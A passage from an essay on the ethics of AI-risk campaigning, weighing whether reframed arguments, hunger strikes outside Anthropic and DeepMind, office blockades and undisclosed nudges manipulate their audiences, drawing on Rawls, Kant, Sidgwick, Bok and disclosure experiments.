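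The Nobel Prize is a slightly different case because it gives Trump a motive to sign a treaty but no reason to think AI is dangerous. Mentioning the prize seems harmless as long as nobody presents it as anything other than a motive, since politicians expect people to tell them what they stand to gain.

### Must a persuader accept her own premises?

Keith Dowding's rule against appealing to reasons one doesn't accept would forbid Nora's talk about God. There is a good case for the rule, because listeners judge an argument partly by whether the speaker finds it convincing. If everyone offers whatever reasons suit the audience, nobody learns what anyone else thinks.

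The rule is most attractive when the borrowed value is ugly. The purity argument for universal health care presented uninsured people as a source of dirt and infection. A liberal who thinks it shameful to feel disgust at the sick, but stirs it up to win support, is trying to produce an emotion she considers faulty, which is manipulation on Noggle's account. Feinberg and Willer mention a related worry, that reframing may win one argument while strengthening values the speaker opposes.

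Few people seem to share this scruple. In the 2015 experiments, fewer than one in ten participants wrote an argument from the other side's values, even with a cash prize for persuading their opponents. But when researchers offered them finished arguments, 80 percent of the liberals and 94 percent of the conservatives who thought the reframed one would work better chose to send it. Apparently, so few had written one themselves because they hadn't thought of reframing or didn't know how to do it.

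Dowding's rule also forbids some arguments that are plainly fine. Suppose a Jewish patient with severe diabetes wants to fast on Yom Kippur, and his Hindu nurse points out that Jewish law requires people to eat when fasting would endanger their lives. She doesn't accept the authority of Jewish law, but he does, and she has described it correctly. He would be worse off if she had kept quiet.

The philosopher John Rawls called arguing from values one does not share "reasoning from conjecture". In a 1997 essay, he described it as arguing from what we take to be other people's basic beliefs to show them that they can accept a political conclusion they thought those beliefs ruled out. He required speakers to be open about what they are doing and to say that they do not assert the premises themselves. The legal philosopher Micah Schwartzman has similarly defended the practice, provided that the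 speaker thinks the conclusion follows from the other person's premises and doesn't pretend to share them.

Nora could argue this way with the conservative who fears for her country's sovereignty. She might say, "I don't care much about sovereignty, but you do, and a country that has lost control of its machines won't have any." Nora accepts that *if* sovereignty matters, it is a reason to control AI, and she offers only that conditional. Understood this way, open conjecture doesn't even break Dowding's rule.

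### The candidate who quotes scripture

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014), Moti Gorin describes a speaker who argues from values he does not share without saying so. Jones, a presidential candidate, needs the votes of religious conservatives. He is very sceptical about God, but he keeps quoting scripture while he argues for his policies. His listeners conclude that he is like them and vote for him.

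Gorin uses the case to argue against the view that manipulation bypasses reason. Jones relies on his voters' reasoning because he needs them to notice the quotations and draw an inference, which is sensible given what they can see. But he has made sure that they start from a false belief about him, so the trickery account can easily explain the case.

Some evidence suggests that reframing often works the way Jones's speeches do. According to Feinberg and Willer, Wolsko and colleagues found that conservatives accepted reframed environmental messages largely because they thought the source was conservative. An open conjecture would lose that advantage, but it might still persuade some people. In a 2019 experiment, conservatives gave more support to a Democratic candidate when he spoke of patriotism and tradition. They knew he was a Democrat but didn't know whether he was sincere.

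So Nora can ask whether her talk would still persuade the congregation if she began by saying that she is an atheist. If it would, they are persuaded by her argument; otherwise, she is relying on their mistaken belief that she is a Christian, even if she never says she is one.

### Translating a reason, adding one, and recruiting for any reason

Some practices called "reframing" are much more honest than others. When Nora tells conservatives that a nation which can't control its machines can't govern itself, she is translating her real reason, which is that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. She brings up self-government to explain why her listeners should care about that, so those who accept her argument have understood her.

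A campaigner might also offer a different reason that she thinks is valid. For example, she might tell progressives that a few companies are gaining too much power. She believes this and thinks a pause would help, but she would want the pause even if the companies were tiny charities. Her argument is honest, but it leaves out her main concern. Nate Soares objects to this omission. In MIRI's essay on courage, one of his examples of what not to say is "we can all agree" that terrorists shouldn't get help with bioweapons, when the speaker's pressing fear is superintelligence. He suggests telling a senator what one believes, then offering to work together where their interests overlap. The senator can then decide how much overlap there is.

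The least honest practice is to recruit people for any reason that works, in the hope that they will adopt the real reason later. Gorin also discusses a case like this, in which Candidate Green runs for president only to cut greenhouse gases. She knows she can't win on that platform, so she asks pollsters which policies are popular, argues well for those, and is elected by people who mostly oppose the climate policies she then carries out. Gorin supposes that the popular policies were also the right ones, so her voters had good reasons for what they did. He still thinks she manipulated them, because she chose the reasons only for their effect. She also hid what she would do with their votes, which matters too.

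One PauseAI organiser used to favour a mild version of this strategy, expecting people who joined for other reasons to start caring about extinction risk, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. After about a year of thinking it over at PauseAI, the organiser publicly gave up the idea, mainly because it hadn't worked. A Facebook group called Artists Against Generative AI, with about 80,000 members, shared PauseAI's material, but nobody acted on it. Media campaigns about copyright drew little attention. The organiser also decided that the strategy would have pointed the movement in the wrong direction even if it had succeeded.

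The organiser now wants PauseAI to put extinction first in everything it does, including protests about other issues. When the group accused Google DeepMind of breaking safety commitments made at a summit in Seoul, it named extinction as a main reason to care in its signs, its speeches and even a comic sketch. The reasons for this approach are mostly strategic, but recruiting the artists this way would have been no more honest if thousands had joined.

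A broad coalition doesn't have to recruit this way. PauseAI US openly welcomes people who want to pause the most advanced AI for any reason, including actors who want to protect their likenesses. An actor who joins can know that some other members fear extinction. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes picture-book illustrators at a London protest with a flag calling AI "the thief of everything". In *Joseph Miller's Quick takes*, Miller writes that PauseAI UK has a separate signup page and its own demands about slowing the most advanced AI development, so newcomers can tell what they are joining.

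PauseAI should also tell the illustrators that a limit on training larger models would leave today's image generators running.

### A talk tested premise by premise

Suppose Nora drafts this argument for the church:

1. God gave human beings charge of the Earth.
2. People who have charge of something may not hand it to a thing they can't control.
3. If companies build a superintelligence soon, it will probably escape human control.
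4. So Christians should support a treaty to stop them.

Nora doesn't believe the first premise, so she should say "you believe that God gave human beings charge of the Earth". She also needs to find out whether her listeners believe it, and what they think follows from it. Some Christians may answer that God promised Noah never again to destroy all life with a flood, and conclude that he won't let a machine destroy it either. If she picks only the verses that help her after hearing this reply, she is no longer trying to work out what their faith implies.

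Nora can assert the second premise as her own, despite its religious language, because a babysitter who leaves a child with an unpredictable stranger has done wrong whether or not God exists.

The third premise is a forecast, and its probability doesn't depend on the audience. Nora thinks the chance of a catastrophe is about one in three, so "probably" is false by her own estimate, and she should write "might". The conclusion also needs a premise she has left out, that a treaty would work. She would have to defend that to atheists as well.

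Suppose she adds that a superintelligence would be an idol. This doesn't translate her worry, though her listeners may find it the most stirring line in the talk. Nora would be happy to have a perfectly safe superintelligence, but it could still be an idol. People can also worship an ordinary chatbot, which her treaty wouldn't restrict. If she keeps the line because it brings in signatures, she is doing on a small scale what Candidate Green did.

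## Do hunger strikes persuade, shame or coerce?

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. He left a letter asking Dario Amodei, the company's head, to meet him, and later said he would fast until Amodei agreed. He was open about what he wanted and how he hoped to get it, so his influence wasn't hidden, but he was plainly doing more than giving Amodei an argument.

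### The fasts of 2025 and 2026

According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London are calling for an end* (2025), Reichstadter, then 45, took only water, vitamins and electrolytes. He wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives by developing AI and to use its resources to halt the global AI race through international negotiations. He also wanted Amodei to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives.

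A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began a fast outside Google DeepMind's office in London, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi asked DeepMind to halt development if other companies did the same. He fainted after about a week and stopped on the advice of two doctors, while Sheremet continued for a while without him. Davis (2026) notes in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* that Reichstadter fasted the longest, for 30 days. Anthropic had not responded publicly by mid-September, and there is no sign that Amodei met Reichstadter.

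Elliot Callender, 22, started another fast outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026. He objects above all to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists eight conditions, any one of which would end his protest. Anthropic could meet one by putting a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products, or another by halting its AI work and spending at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Other conditions depend on governments, on Callender's health, or on whether he finds a better use for his time. Anthropic did not immediately reply when Davis asked for comment. Callender was on his tenth day when Pho (2026) wrote about him in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*.

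### What going hungry can prove

Going without food for a month is miserable and dangerous, and someone who only wanted attention could hold up a placard instead. A hunger strike therefore gives onlookers a reason to think the striker means what he says. Economists call this kind of act a costly signal.

Suppose attention is worth *A* to a protester, and fasting harms him by *C* through hunger and damage to his health. If he doesn't believe AI is dangerous, he will fast only if *A* > *C*. If he does believe it, he also hopes to make a catastrophe less likely, which he values at *V*, so he will fast if *A* + *V* > *C*. When *C* is between *A* and *A* + *V*, only a believer will fast, so anyone who sees him fasting can infer that he is sincere.

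The actual probability of a catastrophe doesn't appear in either inequality. *V* depends on how likely the protester thinks a catastrophe is and how much he thinks fasting will help, so being wrong about AI wouldn't make him fast any less. Nor does the fast show how worried he is. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent may fast for a month if he has great faith in hunger strikes, while someone who puts it at 95 percent won't fast if he thinks they achieve nothing.

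Some people ask why more campaigners don't take desperate measures if they expect the end of the world. Pho describes a gap between the urgency of AI safety advocates and their openness to such measures. Some advocates may be less sure than they sound, but others probably doubt that the measures would work.

Reichstadter's fast gives a passer-by strong evidence that he is sincere but very little evidence about AI. Suppose she starts out thinking he is equally likely to be sincere or pretending, and guesses that one in 100 sincere protesters would fast for a month but only one in 10,000 pretenders would. After seeing him do it, she should be about 99 percent sure that he is sincere. But she already knew that thousands of people sincerely fear AI, so being surer about one more should hardly change her estimate of the danger.

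Reichstadter had also fasted for 14 days in 2022 to make the mayor of Miami-Dade declare a climate emergency. That makes it harder to think he is a cynic. But it also suggests he is more willing to fast than most people, so his fast over AI is weaker evidence that AI alarms him more than other things do.

A fast may still draw people's attention to evidence. Sheremet used his to point out that DeepMind's own head, Demis Hassabis, had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. That signature is a real reason for a passer-by to take the danger seriously, but the fast doesn't make it a stronger one.

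Hunger strikers also address their own side. Machin's *Performances of Death* argues that a fast can create solidarity and a political identity as well as press an opponent. Her example is Marion Wallace-Dunlop, a British suffragette who refused food in prison in 1909 and, in Machin's view, helped define the disciplined "true suffragette". On Thanksgiving Day in 2026, several people joined Callender outside Anthropic around a table set with empty plates. Missing one dinner proves little about anyone's sincerity, but their company may have made him feel less alone.

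### "Do this or I die"

Mark, the bad cook in Klenk's example, tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats her lunch. A hunger striker seems to put a company in a similar position. If he dies, people may hold the company responsible for a death he could have prevented by eating.

*Fragility as strength*, the title of Aitchison's (2022) article on the ethics of hunger strikes, describes the tactic well, because a protester with no money or office becomes harder to ignore as he grows weaker. Much of the debate about hunger strikes concerns prisoners, whose jailers control their lives and have a duty to keep them alive. Anthropic has no such control over a man fasting on the pavement, so it would bear less responsibility for his death than a prison would for a prisoner's.

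*Moral Coercion* defines moral coercion as manipulating people's commitment to morality as a means to wrongful ends. Its examples are taking hostages to win concessions and using human shields to deter an attack. Both work only against people who care whether the innocent die. A hunger striker who is prepared to die uses himself as the hostage and also depends on his opponent's conscience. But preventing extinction isn't a wrongful end, so even a fast that exploits Amodei's conscience may fall outside this definition.

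The best-known accusation of coercion concerns Mohandas Gandhi's fast of 1932. That August the British government granted separate electorates to the people then called untouchables, many of whom now call themselves Dalits. This would let them elect some representatives without the votes of other Hindus. Gandhi, who was in prison, thought this would divide Hindu society and announced that he would fast to the death against it. B. R. Ambedkar, the untouchables' leader, had fought for separate electorates and now had to choose between them and Gandhi's life. He gave up the separate electorates four days into the fast. In return, his people got about twice as many reserved seats, but other Hindus would also vote on who filled them.

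Before the fast began, Ambedkar warned that it would lead Gandhi's followers to terrorise untouchables across the country. Refusing Gandhi could therefore have endangered Ambedkar's own people as well as Gandhi. That comes close to a threat that leaves no reasonable alternative, even if Gandhi wanted no violence. Ambedkar later called the fast "the worst form of coercion against a helpless people", and Gandhi himself later admitted that it had coerced some people.

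Gandhi's power to coerce came from his millions of followers. If a stranger had fasted for the same cause, Ambedkar could safely have ignored him. Reichstadter was much closer to such a stranger, and Anthropic kept working while he fasted. But a fast by someone whom millions admired could be coercive, and after the attack on Sam Altman's home, a company could reasonably worry about how a striker's most unstable admirers would react to his death. A striker can reduce that worry by saying in advance that nobody should avenge him.

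### Gandhi's conditions

In the 1920s, Gandhi set strict limits on fasting. He wrote that people could fast only against someone who loved them, and "not to extort rights but to reform him". A son could fast to make his father stop drinking, for example, but not to get an inheritance. Gandhi said he would not fast against General Dyer, who had ordered the Amritsar massacre, because Dyer regarded him as an enemy.

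The 1932 fast is hard to defend by these standards, at least insofar as it pressured Ambedkar, Gandhi's opponent, who was trying to keep a right his people had just won. The standards also seem too strict. They would rule out most fasts against governments, including that of Wallace-Dunlop, whose jailers didn't love her.

Still, Gandhi was right that a fast can appeal only to a conscience the striker can reach. Amodei doesn't know Reichstadter as a father knows his son, but he has signed the statement on extinction, and many of his employees say they worry about extinction too. Reichstadter seems to have had this in mind. After telling Sheremet how Abraham bargained with God to spare Sodom if it held ten righteous people, he said, "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic."

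This makes companies that admit the danger the most promising targets. An executive who thinks extinction is science fiction can feel only pity for a hunger striker, while one who has publicly worried about it will feel accused. If admitting the danger attracts strikers, companies have a reason to stop admitting it. Joel Rudinow thought pressure was manipulative when somebody aimed it at a supposed weakness. Whether that applies here depends on whether the striker is appealing to a belief he wants Anthropic's staff to act on or picked them only because their consciences make them easier to upset.

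### Chained doors and an appeal to justice

Fasting on a public pavement is generally legal, unlike chaining an office shut. On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, police told them they could continue their protest if they moved a few feet to the pavement, but they refused.

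One of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, stood trial in 2026, and the jury found her guilty of four misdemeanours. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the judge dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of free speech concerns. He sentenced her to 14 days in jail, and she was due to serve seven. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) overlooks Reichstadter. KQED had reported before the trial that police booked him into the county jail for allegedly defying an order to stay away from OpenAI.

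The blockades have continued. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) describes a protest by more than 100 people on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. The protesters included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company in September. Pho's *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (2026) reports that police arrested at least four people, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors.

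In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls defended some civil disobedience, which he defined as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law, usually meant to change a law or policy. People who engage in it appeal to the majority's sense of justice, and they show their respect for the law in general by accepting the penalty. Rawls thought civil disobedience could warn and admonish but should not itself be a threat.

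Kaufmyn's blockade meets part of this description, since she acted in public and stood trial for it. Reichstadter's language also fits, because it appeals to justice. Wilkins quotes him as saying, "None of these companies have a right to do what they're doing", and most people would agree that a company may not gamble with everyone's lives.

But they may not agree that Anthropic or OpenAI is doing so. Rawls had in mind clear injustices, such as denying a minority the vote, which a majority can recognise once it stops ignoring them. People can't use their sense of justice to work out whether a superintelligence would escape control. The jury heard from Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who warns about the technology, and Kaufmyn said she was surprised that it convicted her anyway. The jurors had to decide whether she had broken the law, so the verdict doesn't show that they thought AI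 was safe.

A chain also stops people from using a door, whatever they think of the argument. Rawls warned that interfering with other people's liberties tends to obscure the appeal to justice, and the protesters could have made the same appeal from the pavement. Their refusal to move put them at risk of arrest, which was evidence of their sincerity, but the obstruction gave OpenAI's staff no reason to change their minds. Kaufmyn now wants to turn to City Hall, which is closer to what Rawls had in mind. She thinks legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies".

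### Does the striker mean to die?

The pressure account doesn't justify condemning a fast just because its target feels some pressure. Picket lines also pressure people, and few people think every picket is manipulative.

A striker who will really die unless he gets his way puts the most pressure on his target. Callender doesn't seem to be making that threat, since he has set limits for his health and said he will stop if he passes them. This gives up some leverage, because Anthropic knows it can wait. *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) quotes him telling reporters that "it would be bad press for Anthropic" if he had to fast for more than 40 days to put pressure on it. That sounds more like an unhappy customer threatening to tell everyone about the service than like Mark threatening to hurt himself.

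Other strikers may be tempted to bluff. If a man says he will fast to the death but privately plans to stop in the third week, he is trying to make the company feel guilty about a death he doesn't expect. On the trickery account, that is wrong even if he is right about AI. Trazzi's decision to stop doesn't show that he was bluffing, since people learn their limits only by reaching them.

### A demand to meet and talk

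Suppose a striker asks only for an hour with the head of an AI company. The company can easily grant this without committing itself to anything. The striker would be using pressure to get a hearing, but would still have to persuade the executive by argument. The executive arguably owes somebody this hour, since he has said publicly that his industry might kill everyone.

But the executive probably doesn't owe this particular striker a meeting. If he met everyone who was willing to starve, he would give his time to the most desperate people rather than the best informed, and others would learn that fasting works. He could reasonably offer a public debate or send a senior colleague instead.

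The stakes also don't match the request. An executive who refuses a reasonable meeting deserves some guilt for being aloof, but not as much as if he had killed a man. A striker who says "Meet me or I'll die" threatens him with the guilt of a killing, which is manipulative even though the request is modest. A striker who says "I'm fasting for two weeks to ask for a meeting" doesn't manipulate him, or does so much less. Reichstadter's fast fell between the two, because he said he would continue indefinitely, which implied that he might die without promising that he would.

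### A demand that one company stop alone

A striker who wants Anthropic to stop while its rivals continue is demanding far more. Anthropic can end its own work but not the race, and its defenders would say that if it stopped, less careful companies would take its place. If they are right, the striker is trying to make Anthropic's leaders feel guilty for not doing something that would leave the world no safer.

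They can't base that defence on the claim that one company makes only a small difference, because cutting the chance of extinction by even a hundredth of a percentage point would prevent 800,000 expected deaths. They need to show that leaving the race would do no good at all, or would do harm. They may be right, since a careful developer could find safety methods that others adopt. But a company's leaving could make a treaty more likely, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

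Reichstadter could reply that the guilt is deserved in any case. A man who joins a robbery can't excuse himself by saying that the gang would have found another driver. If building superintelligence is wrong in the same way, a company must not do it even when its rivals will, and its leaders ought to feel the guilt that a fast provokes. If building it is more like staying in a dangerous trade to make the trade safer, the guilt is misplaced. Amodei and Reichstadter disagree about which comparison fits, so each will probably judge the pressure accordingly.

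The hunger strike also puts pressure on Anthropic's employees. Reichstadter called on them as well as Amodei, and a junior engineer had to walk past him on her way to work. She can't stop the company, but she can decide whether to keep working there. She could answer him if he asked why she stays, but if he told her that his hunger was her fault, he would be blaming her for a decision that only he and her employers could change.

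Trazzi's demand avoids most of this trouble. He asked DeepMind to stop if its rivals did, so the company couldn't object that they would overtake it. DeepMind could have agreed the same afternoon without pausing any of its work. The other companies would also have learned something useful from the promise, since each says it can't slow down alone. DeepMind would have needed some other reason to refuse, and the public could fairly have asked for it with or without a hunger strike.

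## Could the tactic be explained to the people it is used on?

Some philosophers propose a publicity test as a guide to right and wrong: could somebody openly explain a tactic to the people she uses it on? A hunger striker can tell a company "I want you to feel responsible for what happens to me" without spoiling the tactic, even if it is uncomfortable to say. An advertiser who chose a photograph because it stops people thinking about the odds could hardly print that reason underneath it.

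### From Kant to nudges

Immanuel Kant gave the best-known version of this test in his 1795 essay "Perpetual Peace", where he wrote that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if its maxim, the rule behind it, is incompatible with publicity. One of his examples is a state that plans to break its treaties whenever its survival is at stake. If the state announced this, others would avoid making treaties with it, so the plan works only while it is secret.

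Kant said that the test can only detect injustice. A ruler with overwhelming power can announce his plans without losing anything, so his openness doesn't make them just. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives a counterexample to the claim that failing the test shows injustice. The police can't announce the date of a raid on the mafia without ruining it, but the raid may still be just. A natural reply is that they could announce a policy of surprise raids. By the same reasoning, a campaign group may keep the date of a protest secret.

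This test is useful only if campaigners explain how the tactic is meant to work, because almost any tactic passes if they describe it vaguely enough. No campaigner would be embarrassed to say "We try to make people understand the danger," but one might be embarrassed to say "We chose this girl's face because parents who look at it stop asking about the odds."

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian who judged actions by how much happiness they produce, thought some actions are right only if they are kept secret. In a passage that Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine* reproduces, he argues that it can be right to teach something openly to one group and wrong to teach it to another. He feared that most people would misuse exceptions to rules such as the one against lying. He thought this opinion should itself be kept fairly secret, a position that the legal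 philosopher David Luban calls "conspiratorial utilitarianism".

A campaigner who expects extinction might be drawn to Sidgwick's view that secrecy can make an otherwise wrong action right. She might think that one exaggeration would save billions of lives, as long as nobody found out that campaigners exaggerate. But people who are wrong about their cause can reason in the same way, and once the public suspects campaigners of doing so, it has grounds to doubt every warning, including the true ones. Sidgwick himself thought there were strong utilitarian reasons for most people to keep believing that secrecy can't make a bad action good.

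Peter Singer applied Sidgwick's distinction more mildly in 2002. He argued that if telling people to make large sacrifices for strangers leads them to give less, moralists should ask for less in public than they think is right. Someone who wants a ban on superintelligence but asks only for safety reports may be reasoning like this. She could probably admit it, though, because "I'd like a ban, but I'm asking for what you might accept" is a fairly ordinary thing to say in politics.

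In the twentieth century John Rawls made publicity a condition on principles of justice, meaning that people must be able to accept the principles while knowing that everyone else knows them too. In *Publicity in morality*, Brad Hooker reports that Rawls traced the idea to Kant through Kurt Baier. Hooker defends a similar condition on moral rules against Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek.

Sissela Bok applied the idea to deception in her book *Lying* (1978). She asked which lies, if any, people could justify to a public of reasonable persons, including those they meant to deceive. Liars tend to consult only their own consciences or friends who share their aims, and both are easy to convince. Bok accepted that a society could openly debate some deceptive practices, such as unmarked police cars, and agree to them in advance.

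In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein adopt a rule from Rawls that forbids a government from choosing any policy it would not be "able or willing to defend publicly" to its citizens. One reason they give is that a government that breaks the rule risks embarrassment or worse if its grounds for a policy come out.

### Willingness, survival and approval

"Able or willing" covers several questions that have different answers. Suppose Nora puts a picture of a crying child on her leaflet. The picture passes the *willingness test* if she would tell her neighbours why she chose it. It passes the *survival test* if it would still move them once she had told them. It passes the *approval test* if they would think, on reflection, that it was a fair way to influence them.

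A shameless campaigner passes the willingness test even with a tactic that everyone resents. A shy man might fail it because he would hate to admit that he rehearsed his compliments to his wife, even though she would be charmed to hear it. A nurse who chats to a boy about football during an injection may lose his attention if she explains why, but he will probably approve afterwards.

The willingness test is the easiest for Nora to use on herself. If she would be ashamed to explain the picture, she probably suspects it is unfair. The survival test is a factual question, which experiments can answer.

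The approval test comes closest to measuring whether a tactic respects people, but it is easy to cheat on, because an advocate can imagine an audience that already agrees with her. If she thinks "They'll thank me once they understand how bad things are", she is assuming what her neighbours are still trying to decide. She also can't rely on the gratitude of a man whom a leaflet has already terrified, since he may be grateful only because he is terrified. She would do better to ask people who haven't seen the leaflet or made up their minds about AI. She could also ask whether they would accept the same method from somebody with the opposite message.

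### Experiments on announced nudges

The philosopher Luc Bovens suspected that many nudges would fail the survival test because they "typically work best in the dark". Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues tested this in *Warning* (2015) with defaults, the options that take effect if a person changes nothing. Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers filled in a hypothetical advance directive, a form for recording how doctors should treat someone who is too ill to speak. It covered five treatments, including dialysis and a feeding tube. On some forms the researchers had already ticked the answers that favoured comfort, and on others the answers that favoured a longer life.

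The researchers told half the participants about the pre-ticked boxes before they filled in the form. They told the other half afterwards, and those participants then filled in a second form with nothing ticked.

| When people learned about the ticks | Chose comfort when comfort was ticked | Chose comfort when longer life was ticked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| After choosing | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
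| Before choosing | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| After choosing, on the second form | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |

The warning may have weakened the default's effect, but it didn't remove it. The ticks didn't change answers to a broader question about the goal of care, where most people wanted comfort. Defaults seem to have more influence when people's preferences are less firm.

In *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?*, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) gave students in Rotterdam €10 each in real money and asked how much they would give to a climate fund. According to their working paper, students who saw no suggested amount gave €1.67 on average, and those who saw a default of €8 gave €3.24. Another group, who also read that the default might influence their decision and was meant to encourage larger gifts, gave €2.85. The difference between the last two groups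 could easily be chance, but with just over 40 students in each, the experiment could also have missed a real drop.

A larger review, *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025), pooled 23 publications with 15,855 participants and also found no sign that disclosure weakens nudges. Disclosed nudges did slightly better than undisclosed ones, but this advantage disappeared when the reviewers looked only at studies that included a group with no nudge. About 88 percent of the results concerned defaults, and only two experiments took place outside a laboratory or an online survey.

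People who read a disclosure don't always take it in. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, notes that in several studies about half the participants or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about its content. Many participants also depended on the researchers for their pay, so a disclosure that made the researchers' wishes clearer may have encouraged them to comply.

Very few of these experiments resemble a campaign. Michaelsen describes one in which a moral appeal to give to charity worked as well after disclosure as before. Messages about what other people do are the closest to a list of signatures. Disclosure made no difference to them in studies of donations and snacks, but it weakened one that encouraged people to pick a risky lottery. None of this shows whether a frightening advert about AI would still persuade people who had been told how it works.

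### Why surviving disclosure is not enough

Carnegie Mellon University quotes David Hagmann, who worked on the advance directive study, as saying that nudges don't depend on deception and "therefore can be employed without ethical concerns", provided the default is the best option for the person. His own experiment gives good reason to doubt that inference. The disclosure told participants that other people's forms had the opposite answers ticked, so the ticks were no guide to which treatment to want, but they still influenced participants. A method can therefore still work after it is disclosed, even when everyone can see that it offers no reason.

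The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that guilt trips and nagging are hard to miss, so they illustrate the same point without an experiment. A mother who tells her son "I'm trying to make you feel guilty so that you'll visit" may get her visit, but she has still manipulated him if he has done nothing to feel guilty about. Noggle adds the example of the preacher Jim Jones, who controlled his followers by exploiting the human tendency to follow the crowd. Noggle thinks this was clearly manipulative, though there seems to be nothing deceptive about it.

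Harmless influence can fail the survival test. A man who wears a good suit to an interview hopes to look tidy and serious. If he opens with "I'm wearing this so that you'll think I always look this way", the suit will probably do him less good. But the interviewer already knew that people dress up for interviews, so she is reacting to the strangeness of the remark rather than to the tactic it describes. Michaelsen warns that disclosures in the experiments can similarly influence people in their own right. In one study, the disclosure seemed to have a larger effect than the default it described.

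So when a tactic stops working after disclosure, it helps to ask what the audience learned. If viewers stop believing five video creators on hearing that one group paid them all, they have learned something about how much the creators' agreement with each other was worth as evidence, and the group was relying on them not to know it. In the case of the suit, the interviewer learns nothing like that. Definitions of manipulation as hidden influence need a distinction like this to avoid counting the suit as manipulation.

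### The sentence the advocate would have to say

For each tactic, the table gives a sentence that a campaigner who relies on the tactic's force could use to disclose it. The answers are judgements, since nobody has tested these sentences.

| Tactic | Disclosure sentence | Would she say it? | Would the tactic still work? | Would the audience approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid fear | "I'm describing this in detail because the bare odds didn't frighten you." | Often | Probably | Yes, if she gives the odds too |
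| Images of children | "This girl isn't evidence of danger, but she'll make you care about it." | Seldom in the advert | Probably | Many would, if evidence follows |
| Mourning | "I'm grieving in front of you so that you'll grieve too, though we may not lose anything." | If her grief is real | Less well | Only if she leaves room for hope |
| Slogans | "I'll keep repeating this because familiar claims seem truer." | Hardly ever | Perhaps a little less | No |
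| Signatory lists | "Many of these people share the same sources, and some know no more than you." | Seldom | Less well | Yes, once they know this |
| Tested messages | "We tried several accurate versions and kept the one that moved people most." | Sometimes | Probably | Probably |
| Reframed values | "I don't share your faith, but I think it gives you a reason to want a treaty." | If she is candid | Less well on those who thought she believed | Yes |
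| Hunger strikes | "I'm going hungry so that you'll feel responsible for me if you refuse." | Yes | Yes | The public might, but the company probably wouldn't |

Repeating a slogan to make it seem truer is the hardest tactic here to defend. It might well still work on people who had been told about it, because a familiar claim doesn't feel as if anybody has tampered with it. But few campaigners would tell their listeners that they were doing this, and few listeners would be glad to hear it.

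Hunger strikes do well on the willingness and survival tests but badly on the approval test, at least among their targets. The target company's disapproval doesn't settle whether the tactic is fair, since hardly anyone likes being pressured. A shopkeeper who resents a boycott of his own shop may still think boycotts of other shops are fair. It would be better to ask the company's executives whether they would consider a hunger strike fair if it targeted another company over a danger they took seriously.

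A campaigner can also use the table to improve her tactics. If she can't bring herself to say the sentence that explains a tactic, she can change the tactic until a more comfortable explanation is true. For example, repeating a slogan is innocent if she can truthfully say, "I'll keep repeating this because you asked me to remind you." The sentence about tested messages is easy to say only if the messages are accurate.

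### Telling donors but not viewers

Campaign groups often explain their methods openly, but not to the people they are trying to persuade. The Center for AI Safety announced in a press release that its podcasts would use "parental instinct", but a father who listens to one will probably never see that release. Other groups describe their strategies in funding appeals or on specialist forums, which are public, though very few viewers read them.

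A strategy that a campaign explains to donors but not to viewers is public by the weakest standard, because people could find out about it. But a publicity test concerns the people the campaign uses the tactic on. Donors already want the campaign to succeed, so their approval is weak evidence that the tactic is acceptable, for the same reason that Bok distrusted the judgment of a liar's friends. The result can resemble Sidgwick's separate teaching for separate audiences, though it is usually unplanned and arises because donors ask how a group will spend their money, while viewers want to know whether AI is dangerous.

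Critics should give these groups some credit for publishing their strategies. Much of the evidence for the charge of manipulation comes from documents that campaigners chose to make public, and a group that keeps its methods private gives critics much less to quote. If critics treat every published strategy as an admission of manipulation, groups will learn not to publish.

Withholding information from viewers is also less serious than telling them something false. If Jacob Coxon's denial of outside help was untrue, he misinformed his audience.

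A thirty-second advert is too short to explain the tactic behind it, but it can show the address of a page that does. Most importantly, that page should agree with what the group tells its donors. If the group writes "We lead with jobs because extinction doesn't move people" in its funding appeal, but only "We're worried about your job" on the page for viewers, it has failed the willingness test with the people it is trying to persuade, however frank it was with everyone else. The group also has a selfish reason to tell viewers early, because in some of the experiments Michaelsen reviews, people thought worse of whoever had nudged them when they learned about the nudge only afterwards.

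## Do those who play down the danger manipulate too?

Nora has a neighbour called Victor, who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is about one in fifty. He also thinks people worry too much, so he writes in his own leaflet that AI is perfectly safe. On Noggle's version of the trickery account, Victor is manipulating his neighbours, just as Nora did when she changed "one in three" to "almost certain", because he wants them to believe something he thinks is false and to be calmer than he thinks the odds justify.

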